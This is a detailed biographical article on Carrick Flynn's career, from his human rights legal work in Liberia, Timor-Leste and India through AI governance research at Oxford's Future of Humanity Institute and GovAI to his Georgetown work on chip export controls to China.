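# The career of Carrick Flynn, AI policy researcher and congressional candidate

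## From Vernonia to Yale Law School and human rights work abroad, to 2015

Carrick Flynn is an American lawyer and policy researcher who helped build a research programme on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Oxford and later worked at Georgetown University in Washington. He is best known for running for Congress in 2022. A political committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent millions of dollars promoting him, but he finished a distant second in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th District.

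### Vernonia, the University of Oregon and Yale

Flynn grew up in Vernonia, a logging town in the Coast Range north-west of Portland. Nearly everything in print about his childhood comes from him or from his campaign, which later based much of its advertising on that childhood. In February 2022 the campaign submitted a biography to Ballotpedia, an online reference work on American elections. According to that biography, he grew up in poverty, and a flood destroyed the family's house and left them homeless. By the same account, he did not expect to go to college until the Ford Family Foundation gave him a full scholarship to the University of Oregon, where he chose economics in the hope of helping other people out of poverty.

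"We lived right at zero," Flynn said in The Hill's *Mystery candidate shakes up Oregon House contest*, explaining that even before the flood his family ate from food banks and wore clothes from churches. The date of the flood, 1996, comes from the same article, since the campaign biography gives no year. Flynn would have been nine or ten, based on the 1986 birth year in his user-maintained biography on the EA Forum, a discussion site.

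Byron Brown, who taught civics and government at Vernonia High School for 24 years, had Flynn as a pupil in both middle school and high school. In Willamette Week's *Six Residents of His District Give Their Impressions of Carrick Flynn* (2022), Brown described a quiet boy who asked a lot of questions, thought before he spoke and was "always the smartest kid in the class". This account from outside the campaign supports Flynn's ties to Vernonia and his academic ability, but Brown did not mention the poverty or the flood.

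The Hill reported that a Ford Foundation scholarship paid for Flynn's studies at both the University of Oregon and Yale. The scholarship came from the Ford Family Foundation in Roseburg, Oregon, which was funded by timber money and is separate from the New York foundation built on the Ford car fortune. Dirk VanderHart of Oregon Public Broadcasting names the foundation correctly in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* (2022), which quotes Flynn calling his way out of rural poverty "a weird lottery thing". Flynn's campaign biography mentions the scholarship only for the University of Oregon.

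The best source for the next part of Flynn's career is his undated curriculum vitae, whose latest entry is a job at Oxford that began in November 2015 and that he still held when he wrote it. It is his own account, but it gives exact dates, names employers and describes each job, and he wrote it for people who might check. He lists a Bachelor of Arts in economics and international studies from the University of Oregon in 2008, *summa cum laude* (the highest grade of honours), and a Juris Doctor, the standard American law degree, from Yale in June 2011. The first of his eight undergraduate awards is "Ford Scholar". Two others, named after a logging firm and the Vernonia Lions Club, seem to be local. As an undergraduate he volunteered at a needle exchange for an HIV charity and sat on the board that heard student conduct cases. At Yale he worked on two journals of international and human rights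 law and on a project that gave legal help to Iraqi refugees. He also lists his admission to the New York bar, without a date.

### Kenya, Liberia and Timor-Leste

Flynn's work abroad began before he finished law school. According to his CV, he went to Kenya as an undergraduate, to Liberia as a law student, and to Timor-Leste for the first time a year before he received his law degree. Profiles written during the campaign tend to present his life as a sequence of poverty, scholarship, Yale and then service abroad. The Hill, for instance, lists his work in the three countries after mentioning Yale.

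From June to December 2006, Flynn was an intern with the East African Center for the Empowerment of Women and Children, a community development organisation in Takaungu, on the Kenyan coast. He made two fundraising videos, taught after-school classes, helped with a rural health survey, built a website and kept school records. In the summer of 2008, back in Oregon, he answered the telephone, kept files and drafted court papers at a Portland law office before starting at Yale.

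From June to October 2009, Flynn was a legal clerk in Monrovia, Liberia, for the Carter Center, the human rights and peace organisation founded by former US president Jimmy Carter. When Liberia's civil wars ended in 2003, the country had two systems of justice. Formal courts applied written law modelled on American law, while in much of the countryside people took their disputes to chiefs, who decided them by custom. Flynn was the only staff member of a Legal Working Group, a panel of senior Liberian lawyers responsible for restructuring the country's justice system.

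According to Flynn, the panel wanted Liberian law to meet international human rights standards and the legal system to be able to handle the number of people who needed it. It sought to do both mainly by bringing the customary courts inside the formal system. A poor country cannot quickly put a trained magistrate in every district, but the chiefs are already there hearing cases, so joining the two systems extends the state's reach. It also lets the state correct customary rulings that violate somebody's rights, which matters most for women and people accused of crimes. But if formal law overrides custom too often, chiefs and villagers have little reason to cooperate, and if it seldom does, the human rights standards go unenforced.

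Flynn wrote research reports for the panel, met Liberian and United Nations officials, and traveled to rural areas to discuss the plan with traditional chiefs. He also designed the course on human rights and "gender justice" that all Liberian magistrates were to take. The CV is the only source for this work. Flynn wrote there of a "planned future integration" of the two systems, so the merger was still a plan when he left. He served the panel for five months as a student, so he cannot take much credit or blame for its fate. In a 2022 Willamette Week interview, *Carrick Flynn Says He's No Instrument of Crypto Cash*, he said he had lived in Liberia "for long periods of time" and had malaria for a month. The CV lists only one stay there, which lasted those five months.

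Timor-Leste, a small South-East Asian country that became independent in 2002, took up more of Flynn's time than any other place. In the summer of 2010 he worked in the capital, Dili, for the Asia Foundation, an American development organisation. The country had few law books of its own, and he helped write what he calls the first ethics textbook based on its law. He also compared ways of running rural paralegal programmes, in which people with some legal training but no law degree help villagers use the law.

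He returned in October 2011, four months after graduating, first as a volunteer for the charity Progressio. He drafted the agreement between eight local and international organisations that were bidding together for a five-million-dollar European Union grant. From December 2011 to November 2012 he worked for the Asia Foundation again, on two successive contracts. Under the first he edited more textbooks and helped write a statistical report on the country's legal profession. Under the second he ran a research project on the 2012 elections, his first substantial experience of running research. The foundation gave Timorese political parties a text-messaging system, and the researchers studied how the parties used it to reach voters and manage themselves. Flynn directly managed three people and supervised two partner organisations with 15 staff between them.

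### The Bihar petition

The CV has no entry for the ten months after that. In October 2013 Flynn went to Delhi on a Bernstein Fellowship, through which Yale Law School pays recent graduates to do human rights work. Until May 2014 he worked at the Human Rights Law Network, a collective of Indian lawyers and activists, researching and drafting petitions to state high courts and the Supreme Court. The petitions covered subjects including child marriage, unethical clinical trials, access to contraceptives and the treatment of pregnant women with HIV.

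Flynn writes in his biography that during this period he drafted a rejoinder (a petitioner's written reply to the other side's defence) that led a court to order the state of Bihar to plan how to allocate more than a billion US dollars to maternal and child health.

He does not name the case. The most likely candidate is one that the network brought in March 2011 in the High Court at Patna, Bihar's capital, with a local organisation, the Centre for Health and Resource Management. The petition drew on a fact-finding visit to the district of Munger. According to the Center for Reproductive Rights' summary, *Centre for Health and Resource Management v. State of Bihar and Others*, it described clinics without electricity, toilets, running water or blood supplies, officials who charged pregnant women for services that should have been free, and women who never received the cash payments that national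 policy guaranteed them. The lawyers argued that the Indian constitution and international law obliged Bihar to provide maternal care. They also made an argument new to such cases, that denying the care amounted to cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. Courts usually apply that standard to prisoners, but the lawyers argued that a poor woman in Munger is in a similar position because she has nowhere to turn but the state.

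On 20 March 2012, the court told Bihar's health secretary to account for all the money spent under the National Rural Health Mission, the central government's programme for rural care. According to the Center for Reproductive Rights, the state had less than three weeks to produce receipts for nearly $680 million. In a one-page order of 25 June 2012, *Centre For Health And Resource Management Versus Union Of India & Ors* (2012), the Patna High Court said it was "not satisfied" with the state's reply. It demanded a new affidavit on the facilities and equipment in every district, with further reports every three months. Human Rights Law Network's press release, *Patna High Court ‘Not Satisfied’ with Bihar Government*, put Bihar's maternal death rate at 300 per 100,000 births. It also said the court had found that the state misappropriated funds, but the June order contains no such finding.

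All this happened before Flynn reached India. The one order issued during his fellowship is dated 11 March 2014. Human Rights Law Network's *Patna HC orders state to probe denial of maternal healthcare* reports that the judges again found the state's information inadequate, this time on health centres in 38 districts, and directed the district judge in Munger to inspect the facilities there. The release does not mention a spending plan, a billion dollars or Flynn.

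The records support part of Flynn's story. His employer was running a case of the kind he describes while he worked there, and it depended on whether the state's accounts could be believed, a question on which a careful rejoinder might move a judge. The billion-dollar figure comes from Flynn. It may refer to a later order or another case, but it matches nothing in the accounts published by the court or the two organisations. Even in Flynn's wording, the court ordered a plan for allocating money, which doesn't show that any money reached clinics. Other lawyers had also been pressing the case for two and a half years before he joined them.

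Flynn's second Bernstein placement, from August to December 2014, was with SUARAM, a human rights group in Malaysia. He wrote press releases, mainly about free speech, and urgent appeals to the UN's special rapporteurs, the independent experts who take up individual complaints with governments. He also researched the laws the Malaysian government could use against civil society groups.

These two placements are relevant to a claim in Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022), that he graduated from Yale but "has never practiced law". If practising means representing clients as a licensed attorney, no job on his CV after Yale contradicts this. But readers could easily take the phrase to mean that he never used his degree, which is wrong. He held a New York licence, drafted petitions for India's highest court and had charge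 of some of the cases he worked on. The campaign's biography on Ballotpedia is less precise. It says he went from Yale into "economic development and job creation", which is a poor description of a CV full of legal textbooks, court petitions and appeals to the UN.

### Ethiopia and effective altruism

From February to July 2015 Flynn lectured at Jimma University in south-western Ethiopia. He taught criminal evidence and advanced international law to master's students, worked on the university's internal development, particularly on gender, and joined the board of its law journal. His pay must have been small, since he told Willamette Week that he had lived on $8,000 in 2015. He also said his Yale contemporaries were making more than a million, though few lawyers can have earned that much four years out of law school. VanderHart describes the period after graduation as five years of travelling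 the world for legal and human rights work. On Flynn's CV, the period lasted a little under four years, from October 2011 to July 2015, and the listed posts cover about 33 months of it.

Flynn discovered effective altruism (EA) in Ethiopia. EA is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. It starts from the idea that good causes differ enormously in what they achieve, so the same donation might save several lives in one place and achieve little in another. Someone who accepts this should compare the options before choosing, and be ready to give up a favorite cause if another does more good. Some effective altruists apply this reasoning to their careers by "earning to give", taking the best-paid work they can find and donating much of the salary. By that logic, one of Flynn's rich classmates might have done more good than he did,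 if the classmate donated enough.

The idea's appeal to Flynn is easy to understand, since he had worked in six countries on projects ranging from school records to clinical trials. In 2022 he described his career as "just trying to do whatever helps people the most", which is close to a definition of EA. But he said this after seven years in and around the movement, so it is weak evidence of how he thought when he worked in Kenya or Liberia.

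Many effective altruists also believe in longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future is a leading moral priority. They argue that people who will live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, and that if humanity survives, there could be vastly more of them. The harm from a catastrophe that ended civilisation would therefore go far beyond the deaths at the time, and even a small cut in its probability could do more good than a great deal of ordinary charity. Critics answer that nobody can estimate such probabilities with confidence, and that the calculations can be used to justify neglecting people who are suffering now. The second objection bore directly on Flynn's own work, since he had spent his career on maternal deaths and police abuses.

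Longtermists worry most about engineered or natural pandemics and about advanced AI, and Flynn went on to work on both. A lawyer could work on the AI problem through AI governance, the study and design of the laws, institutions and norms that shape how advanced AI is built and used. Its questions include what a government should require of a company before it releases a powerful system, and how rival states could check that each is keeping to an agreement. In 2015 very few people worked on such questions full time. Several of them were at Oxford, where Flynn took a job that November running an office.

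## The Future of Humanity Institute and the founding of GovAI

The office belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The institute opened in 2005 with an initial term of three years, according to its *FHI Final Report*. Its early work was mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, but its staff also began to publish on the gravest dangers facing humanity, which few academics then studied. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the risks from machines far more capable than people. Flynn arrived in 2015.

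### From office manager to assistant director

Flynn's first contract was for three weeks. He recalled in 2017 that he flew from the United States on four days' notice to take it, because he wanted a chance to learn the field. His CV from the time lists the duties of an acting office manager, including supplies, accounts, travel, the library and a redesign of the office. It also lists legal research for Bostrom, on an unspecified subject. Flynn later called this "working my way up from the mail room", and warned that his route was probably not typical, since he had arrived with a strong CV.

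By his own account, Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year by September 2017 and was project manager of its AI strategy programme. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of that programme. *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to a national assessment of British research, dates the centre to 2018 and names the political scientist Allan Dafoe as its leader. Flynn's staff biography at Georgetown gives his title at the centre as "founding Assistant Director". After he moved to Washington, he stayed connected to the centre as a research affiliate, according to his author page at the Brookings Institution.

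In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at FHI, GovAI's parent institute. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit organisation. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024.

Press coverage of the 2022 campaign tended to omit that FHI had hired Flynn to run an office, not as a researcher. KOIN, a Portland television station, introduced him as a former researcher at Oxford who had "founded an organization" working on AI. "Researcher" is a fair description, since he had co-authored a paper with Bostrom by 2016, but recruitment and management took up much of his time after he was hired. Oxford's case study names eight staff behind its AI research and leaves him out. This is only weak evidence that he did not contribute to that research, because the list also omits three of his co-authors on a paper the university cites.

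The campaign seems to have preferred the word "co-founded", though this may be a paraphrase, since it appears in an AI-generated abstract of the campaign web page *Meet Carrick* (Flynn for Oregon, 2022). The word is defensible because Flynn recruited for FHI and managed its AI strategy programme before GovAI existed, and was GovAI's assistant director from the start. KOIN's "founded" gives him too much credit, because Dafoe was the centre's director.

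### The 2017 essay

On 27 September 2017, Flynn published *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on the EA Forum. He wrote in a personal capacity, for effective altruists who already wanted to work on advanced AI. Several colleagues commented on drafts, including Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who later supported Flynn's run for Congress. Flynn told readers that the field needed them but that most, however talented, could not yet contribute directly.

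The obstacle was a shortage of what Flynn called disentanglement research, which he described as a "squishy made-up term" for work that turns vague, tangled questions into ones that other researchers can study. Ben Garfinkel, a colleague at FHI, supplied an example for the essay, the question of how advanced AI might arrive and how policy should differ in each case. Progress might be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution, or a sudden breakthrough might take machines from roughly their present level to beyond human ability at nearly everything. Somebody has to sort these possibilities into clear types before anyone can say that a given law would help in one type and do harm in another.

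Flynn expected disentanglement to come first, producing questions that ordinary researchers could handle. The answers would show which strategy to pursue, and only then would large numbers of people have policies to promote. He thought very few people could do disentanglement, and that the only way to identify them was by whether they had done it before. He called Bostrom a master of it and said that he himself had tried and failed.

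This order of work was one reason to delay most policy work. The other was that early choices are hard to undo. A legislature that has just passed a law after heavy lobbying will not readily pass its opposite, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Flynn did not know whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, build national AI laboratories, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He also didn't trust ordinary political instincts to answer such questions. He had heard at least minimally plausible arguments, all counterintuitive to him, that openness and antitrust law might be harmful in this area and that invasive surveillance might be useful.

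Flynn thought only three recommendations to governments were robust enough to make immediately: fund safety research, commit to a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, that governments should fund joint research projects in fairly neutral countries, open to any state. Miles Brundage, another FHI researcher, doubted the fourth in a comment that Flynn printed in an endnote. Brundage wrote that big new projects might leak information and politicise the subject, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that opened themselves to inspection.

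Flynn urged the rest of his readers to gain skills and seek positions of influence, above all in the US federal government, even when success was unlikely, if it would have a large effect. Depending on how fast AI developed, there might be little time between working out a strategy and having to act on it, and people who began their careers then would be too late. His list of useful paths included "party and electoral politics", the one he took himself in 2022.

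He also asked for people to work in management and administration, which he knew best. FHI alone had four operations jobs to fill within months, and research groups could not take on new researchers, even when they found them, without people to handle operations. One reviewer warned against encouraging well-qualified people to take junior office jobs in the hope of moving into research, as Flynn had done, because it could make relations at work awkward. Flynn replied that this was probably, or at least plausibly, right.

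The best objection in the comments came from a reader who claimed an inside view of Washington. The reader argued that some of these questions may never have clear answers, so waiting for certainty could mean waiting forever while other people acted. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and Washington think tanks were setting up AI programmes. People who speak early tend to gain influence and shape how officials think about a subject. The reader warned that if careful researchers held back, "it will mean the implementation of less considered policy."

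Flynn's point that laws are hard to reverse strengthens this objection. Holding back keeps options open only if everybody does it. If less careful people legislate anyway, their laws will be the ones that are hard to undo. His advice to seek influential positions partly answers the objection, but he also asked people to stay mostly quiet about policy once they had those positions. By 2020 he was proposing specific export controls on computer chips.

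Another commenter doubted that clever generalists could disentangle much by thinking. The commenter suggested that ten of them theorising about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that someone with years of experience could refute in minutes. Governments and companies, in the commenter's view, were no simpler.

The EA Forum wiki entry *Disentanglement research* credits Flynn with coining the term, and more than twenty later posts and comments link to his essay, most of them from 2018 to 2021. One, from 2019, is a question about how people would define the term. The essay is now labelled "No longer endorsed" at the top, with no date or reason. A commenter asked for an update after three years, and no reply from Flynn appears, so it is unclear whether he dropped the advice to wait or only thought that the job market had changed.

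### Policy for superintelligent machines

In his paper with Bostrom and Dafoe, Flynn attempted the kind of research that he said he could not do. They revised it for several years and changed its title twice. "Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence" (2016) became "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI", and was published as a book chapter, "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI", in 2020. The abstract of the first version said that superintelligence could plausibly arrive in the coming decades or century. The final version assumes that it will and considers what would follow for policy.

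A desideratum is something desirable, and in this paper it means a quality that deserves more weight in policy for superintelligent AI than it gets in policy today. The desiderata were meant to be acceptable to people of very different politics, so the paper proposes changes of direction instead of arguing for any one ideology. Suppose that *X* is the weight somebody now gives to economic equality, and *Y* is the set of unusual circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The aim is to find a function *f* such that, in those circumstances, the same person should give equality the weight *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). If *f* adds something to every starting value, a socialist and a libertarian will still disagree about equality, but both should care about it more than they did. Drawn as arrows from every starting position, these shifts would form a vector field, hence the subtitle, "A Vector Field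 Approach". The method works only if the arrows show some pattern, because if superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, *f* would just be a list of separate answers.

One desideratum is "universal benefit", which means that everybody alive during the transition should get a share of the gains. The argument is that if superintelligence might destroy humanity, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares the risk, so fairness requires that she also share the benefit if things go well. People who care little about fairness have a selfish reason to agree. Nobody yet knows who will build such a system or grow rich from it, and for most people a first fortune is worth much more than a second, so agreeing to share the gains works like insurance.

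Another is "mind crime prevention", which means governing AI so that people do not mistreat digital minds capable of feeling. The authors thought society could easily overlook such suffering. A digital mind may have no face or voice to show distress, officials have never had to consider its welfare, and a developer could copy it cheaply in vast numbers. Developers might also create such minds by accident, since training an AI system often involves making and discarding many versions.

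Agreement is harder to imagine on some of the other desiderata. Under "conditional stabilization," somebody should be able to take drastic measures in time to avert a global catastrophe if nothing milder would work, and those measures might include intensive global surveillance. Bostrom and colleagues also want power to stay widely spread and individuals to keep control over their own lives. They do not rank the desiderata, and their method gives only the direction in which each one should move, so it cannot settle a conflict between two of them. They left concrete proposals to later work.

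### The Windfall Clause

GovAI's researchers soon developed a plan that would serve universal benefit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and four colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to giving away a share of any extremely large profits. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2020 conference on AI and ethics. The plan also fits one of the exceptions in Flynn's essay, since a firm that signed would be making a legally enforceable commitment to the common good.

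The clause is meant for profits that no firm could earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. A firm owes nothing until its annual profit passes 0.1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Above that threshold the rates rise in bands, as in an income tax, and each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

The paper's example is a firm that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. That profit is just under 1.9 per cent of world output.

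| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Firm's profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm gives away a little under 10 per cent of its profit and keeps about $4.5 trillion. Because no rate exceeds 50 per cent, it always gains by earning more. The small charge in the second band is meant to show that signatories intend to pay and to test the system before the sums become enormous.

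"The Windfall Clause" argues that a board could justify promising $488 billion a year because the expected cost is low when the firm makes the promise. It assumes that a firm in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the necessary profits by 2060 and would then pay the same sum every year forever. Discounting future payments at about 10 per cent a year, it puts the expected cost at $649 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year. The estimate is sensitive to the discount rate. At exactly 10 per cent it comes to about $1 billion, so the paper must have used a slightly higher rate.

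The low expected cost also supports the paper's legal argument. American company directors must act in the company's interest, but courts allow them to give to charity. Courts also judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. The paper compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Those options eventually brought a gain of more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for so small a company, but they were reasonable when Facebook issued them.

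One serious objection is that governments should tax such profits instead. Elected governments are accountable to voters for how they spend money, while whoever distributes a private windfall may not be accountable to anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxation might be better overall, and said the clause could reduce a firm's obligations if taxes were already heavy. But the clause needs only a few firms to sign, not the political majority that a new tax requires. It could also pay people anywhere, while revenue from a national tax tends to stay in the country that collects it.

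The point about borders is the stronger part of the reply. A few American or Chinese companies might earn the windfall while workers in Kenya or Timor-Leste lost their jobs, and no existing tax system would compensate them. The point about ease is weaker, because a measure that depends on persuading firms will not bind those that refuse. The authors also worried that signatories might escape their obligations through accounting tricks or outright evasion, and thought careful drafting could only partly prevent this. *Democratising AI* (2023) nonetheless presents the clause as a middle way of sharing AI profits where taxation might fall short.

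Nobody can separate Flynn's share of this work from his co-authors'. The order of names does not show it, since he is listed second on the 2019 version of the Windfall Clause paper and third in Oxford's citation of the published version. Oxford also traces the idea behind the clause to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out before Flynn came to FHI.

He also appears on two much larger reports, where his part was probably small. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), on how criminals and hostile states might exploit AI, lists him fifteenth of 26 authors. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), on how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their systems, lists him 54th of 59. A note in the 2020 report explains that, after the five lead authors, the names run roughly in order of contribution,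 and that being listed does not imply agreement with everything in the report. By the time of that report, in April 2020, his listed affiliation had changed from Oxford to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown.

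## Georgetown, chip export controls and the pandemic plan

CSET studies technology and national security for American policymakers. On 28 February 2019, Muehlhauser (2019) wrote in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* that Georgetown had announced its launch that day. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence services' research agency. In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Matheny said that demand for policy analysis of AI "has grown much faster than the supply".

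The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records a founding grant of $55 million over five years. Two more grants in 2021 took the centre's funding past $100 million, according to CSET. Open Philanthropy worried that the centre might draw officials' attention to AI too soon and lead to harmful regulation, much as Flynn had warned in his 2017 essay.

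Politico reported that Flynn left Oxford for Washington in 2018, the year before CSET opened. This is possible because CSET staff were at work before the launch. On 10 January 2019, Matheny (2019) wrote to the Commerce Department on CSET letterhead about an "ongoing project" on exports of AI technology. Flynn's first brief for CSET came out 13 months later and repeats much of the letter, in places word for word. Both texts also say, apparently by mistake, that in 2016 the United States stopped Intel from selling chips for a Chinese supercomputer, although a news story in the letter's references reported the ban in April 2015. Flynn may have helped draft the letter, which would put him at CSET by about the end of 2018, or he may have taken over the text when he arrived. Only Matheny signed the letter, and Flynn's CSET staff page gives no dates.

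As a congressional candidate, Flynn had to file a *Financial Disclosure Report* (2022) with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, in which he certified that he had resigned from Georgetown in September 2020. He therefore spent about two years there at most.

### What a government can usefully control

Four of the five publications on Flynn's CSET page are about export controls, which are government limits on selling specified goods or technology to other countries. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) assesses which ingredients of an AI system the United States could keep from China without hurting itself more than China.

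| Item | Flynn's advice in February 2020 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms, data without military use | No new controls | Much of it is free online, and controls would damage American research |
| Software, trained algorithms and data for specific military or police uses | Rely on existing controls, extended where needed | Current lists cover them, and sellers already guard against copying |
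| Chipmaking equipment | Much stricter controls, as a priority | A few firms in allied democracies make it, and it is very hard to copy or steal |
| Advanced AI chips | Only narrow controls on particular buyers and uses | Broad controls would push China to make its own |

Flynn compared general-purpose software to a machinist's shop, where engineers make specialised tools. American companies give the software away because outsiders improve it for free and new employees already know how to use it. If the United States restricted it, he wrote, American researchers would be mailing encyclopedias to one another while everyone else had Wikipedia. He also feared that controls would drive away foreign researchers and worsen the government's already poor relations with Silicon Valley.

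This part of the brief is the most outdated. Flynn assumed that a trained system does one narrow job, and that anything general is therefore untrained and harmless by itself. A large language model is both trained and general, so it fits neither of his first two categories.

Equipment was a better target because it is bulky, rare and easy to track. The most important machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, a process called photolithography. Flynn noted that a single firm built the most advanced ones, a few dozen a year at $116 million each, and could not keep up with orders.

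Flynn wanted equipment controls to come before any broad controls on chips, and he cited the Intel case as evidence. When China could not buy Intel's processors for its TaihuLight supercomputer, it used Chinese ones, and TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, while the Chinese chip industry gained the money and the experience. Flynn thought the Chinese processors might have been made with imported equipment, which would explain why a ban on chips alone had failed. But he raised this only as a possibility, and one supercomputer is weak evidence for a rule about a whole industry.

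Flynn returned to data in CSET's *Messier than Oil*, written with Husanjot Chahal and Ryan Fedasiuk. They asked whether China's huge stores of data would give it an advantage in military AI, and concluded that the amount of raw data is a poor measure of that advantage. It helps more to be first to have data cleaned, labelled and ready to train a system for a particular use. Commercial data transfers poorly to military tasks, so records of Chinese shoppers are unlikely to help much on a battlefield.

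### Keeping China dependent

The fullest version of the argument is *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), which Flynn wrote with his CSET colleague Saif Khan. The paper starts with the rising cost of chip factories. Each generation of smaller transistors makes computing faster and cheaper but costs more to manufacture, so companies drop out. As of 2019, 94 chipmakers could make chips with transistors of 180 nanometres or less, or planned to. At 5 nanometres there were three, one each from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.

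Equipment makes up as much as 80 per cent of the cost of building a chip factory. American, Dutch and Japanese firms held over 90 per cent of the equipment market, and China produced about 2 per cent. Khan and Flynn concluded that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could together decide whether China had advanced factories. All three already required licences to export photolithography machines capable of 45 nanometres or below, but they usually granted them. Khan and Flynn wanted them to stop granting these licences. If they did, China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent as its existing machines wore out. That estimate assumes the controls succeed completely and China loses every factory at that level, and it does not measure how likely this is.

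The second half of the plan was to keep selling the chips to China. Once only democracies could make the chips, they could refuse to supply the Chinese army and the agencies that run mass surveillance while still selling to ordinary businesses. Lawyers call these end-user and end-use controls, because they depend on who is buying and for what. The sales would keep money flowing to Western firms and give Chinese companies little reason to buy worse chips at home. Flynn made the same two-part case in an article for Brookings' TechStream, this time stressing human rights. The controls are difficult to enforce because a Chinese cloud company can rent the same chip to both a retailer and a police bureau.

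Khan and Flynn presented the plan to a Commerce Department advisory committee on 29 July 2020. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls* (2020), Khan told the committee that acting without every partner would be "worse than doing nothing at all". If only American firms stopped selling, China would buy from Dutch or Japanese ones, and the United States would lose the revenue without slowing China much. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, also listed on Flynn's page, adds that Taiwan in particular might be reluctant to restrict chips. Flynn also told the committee to "use precision" and to be careful with anything that might disturb trade. He said an AI arms race was in nobody's interest, although a rival that loses its chip factories because of export controls may well believe that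 one has started.

### Would China just build its own machines?

If cutting off chips drives China to make its own, cutting off chipmaking machines should drive it to make those too. The equipment industry noticed this early. In a 3D InCites article, Pasetti, of the trade association SEMI, asked why the United States should want China to depend on American chips but not on American chipmaking tools.

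Ansgar Baums developed the objection in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). As far as Baums knew, the idea of chip "choke points" came from the 2020 articles by Flynn and Khan, though Matheny's letter had already made the argument for equipment. Baums wrote that before the American controls, Beijing spent tens of billions of dollars on its chip industry with poor results, because Chinese companies preferred better and cheaper foreign products. The controls took away that choice, which gave struggling Chinese suppliers customers, and the Communist Party's leaders stopped tolerating waste and corruption in the industry. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* likewise finds that unilateral American controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools.

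Khan and Flynn gave a partial answer in 2020. China already planned to spend $150 billion to become independent in chips by 2030, so it had a motive regardless of US policy. But it lacked engineers with decades of experience building chipmaking machines. Chip sales are also easier to control than machine sales, because a seller can refuse a dangerous customer at each order, while a delivered machine can make chips for anyone for years.

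So far the evidence on the most advanced machines favours Khan and Flynn. Khan predicted in July 2020 that China would need "at least a decade" to develop industry-leading equipment. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) discusses a Reuters report that China had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, the most advanced kind, but puts commercial use no earlier than 2030.

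Khan and Flynn also wrongly predicted that the Dutch ban on exporting extreme ultraviolet machines would keep Chinese factories from getting beyond 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes a 5-nanometre process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, that uses older immersion machines and prints each layer in several passes. The process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than the Taiwanese equivalent, and as few as one chip in five works, but SMIC and Huawei have accepted the losses. Khan and Flynn had wanted to withhold those older machines too, so the failure of their forecast is also an argument for their full proposal.

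### The American rules since 2022

The United States first succeeded in restricting chipmaking equipment in 2019, before Flynn had published anything on the subject. That year the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of extreme ultraviolet machines to China, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. Flynn left Georgetown two years before the Commerce Department issued its much broader rule of 7 October 2022, and there is no evidence that he caused it.

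The 2022 rule also restricted equipment, but it differed from Flynn's plan in three ways. It restricted advanced chips for civilian buyers as well as for the army and police. Washington announced it before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to match it. Its equipment controls targeted factories making logic chips at about 16 nanometres and below, which left China access to many of the older machines that Khan and Flynn wanted to block. CNAS (2023) criticised the rule for reasons similar to theirs, arguing that the United States would do better to keep China dependent and hold the power to cut it off.

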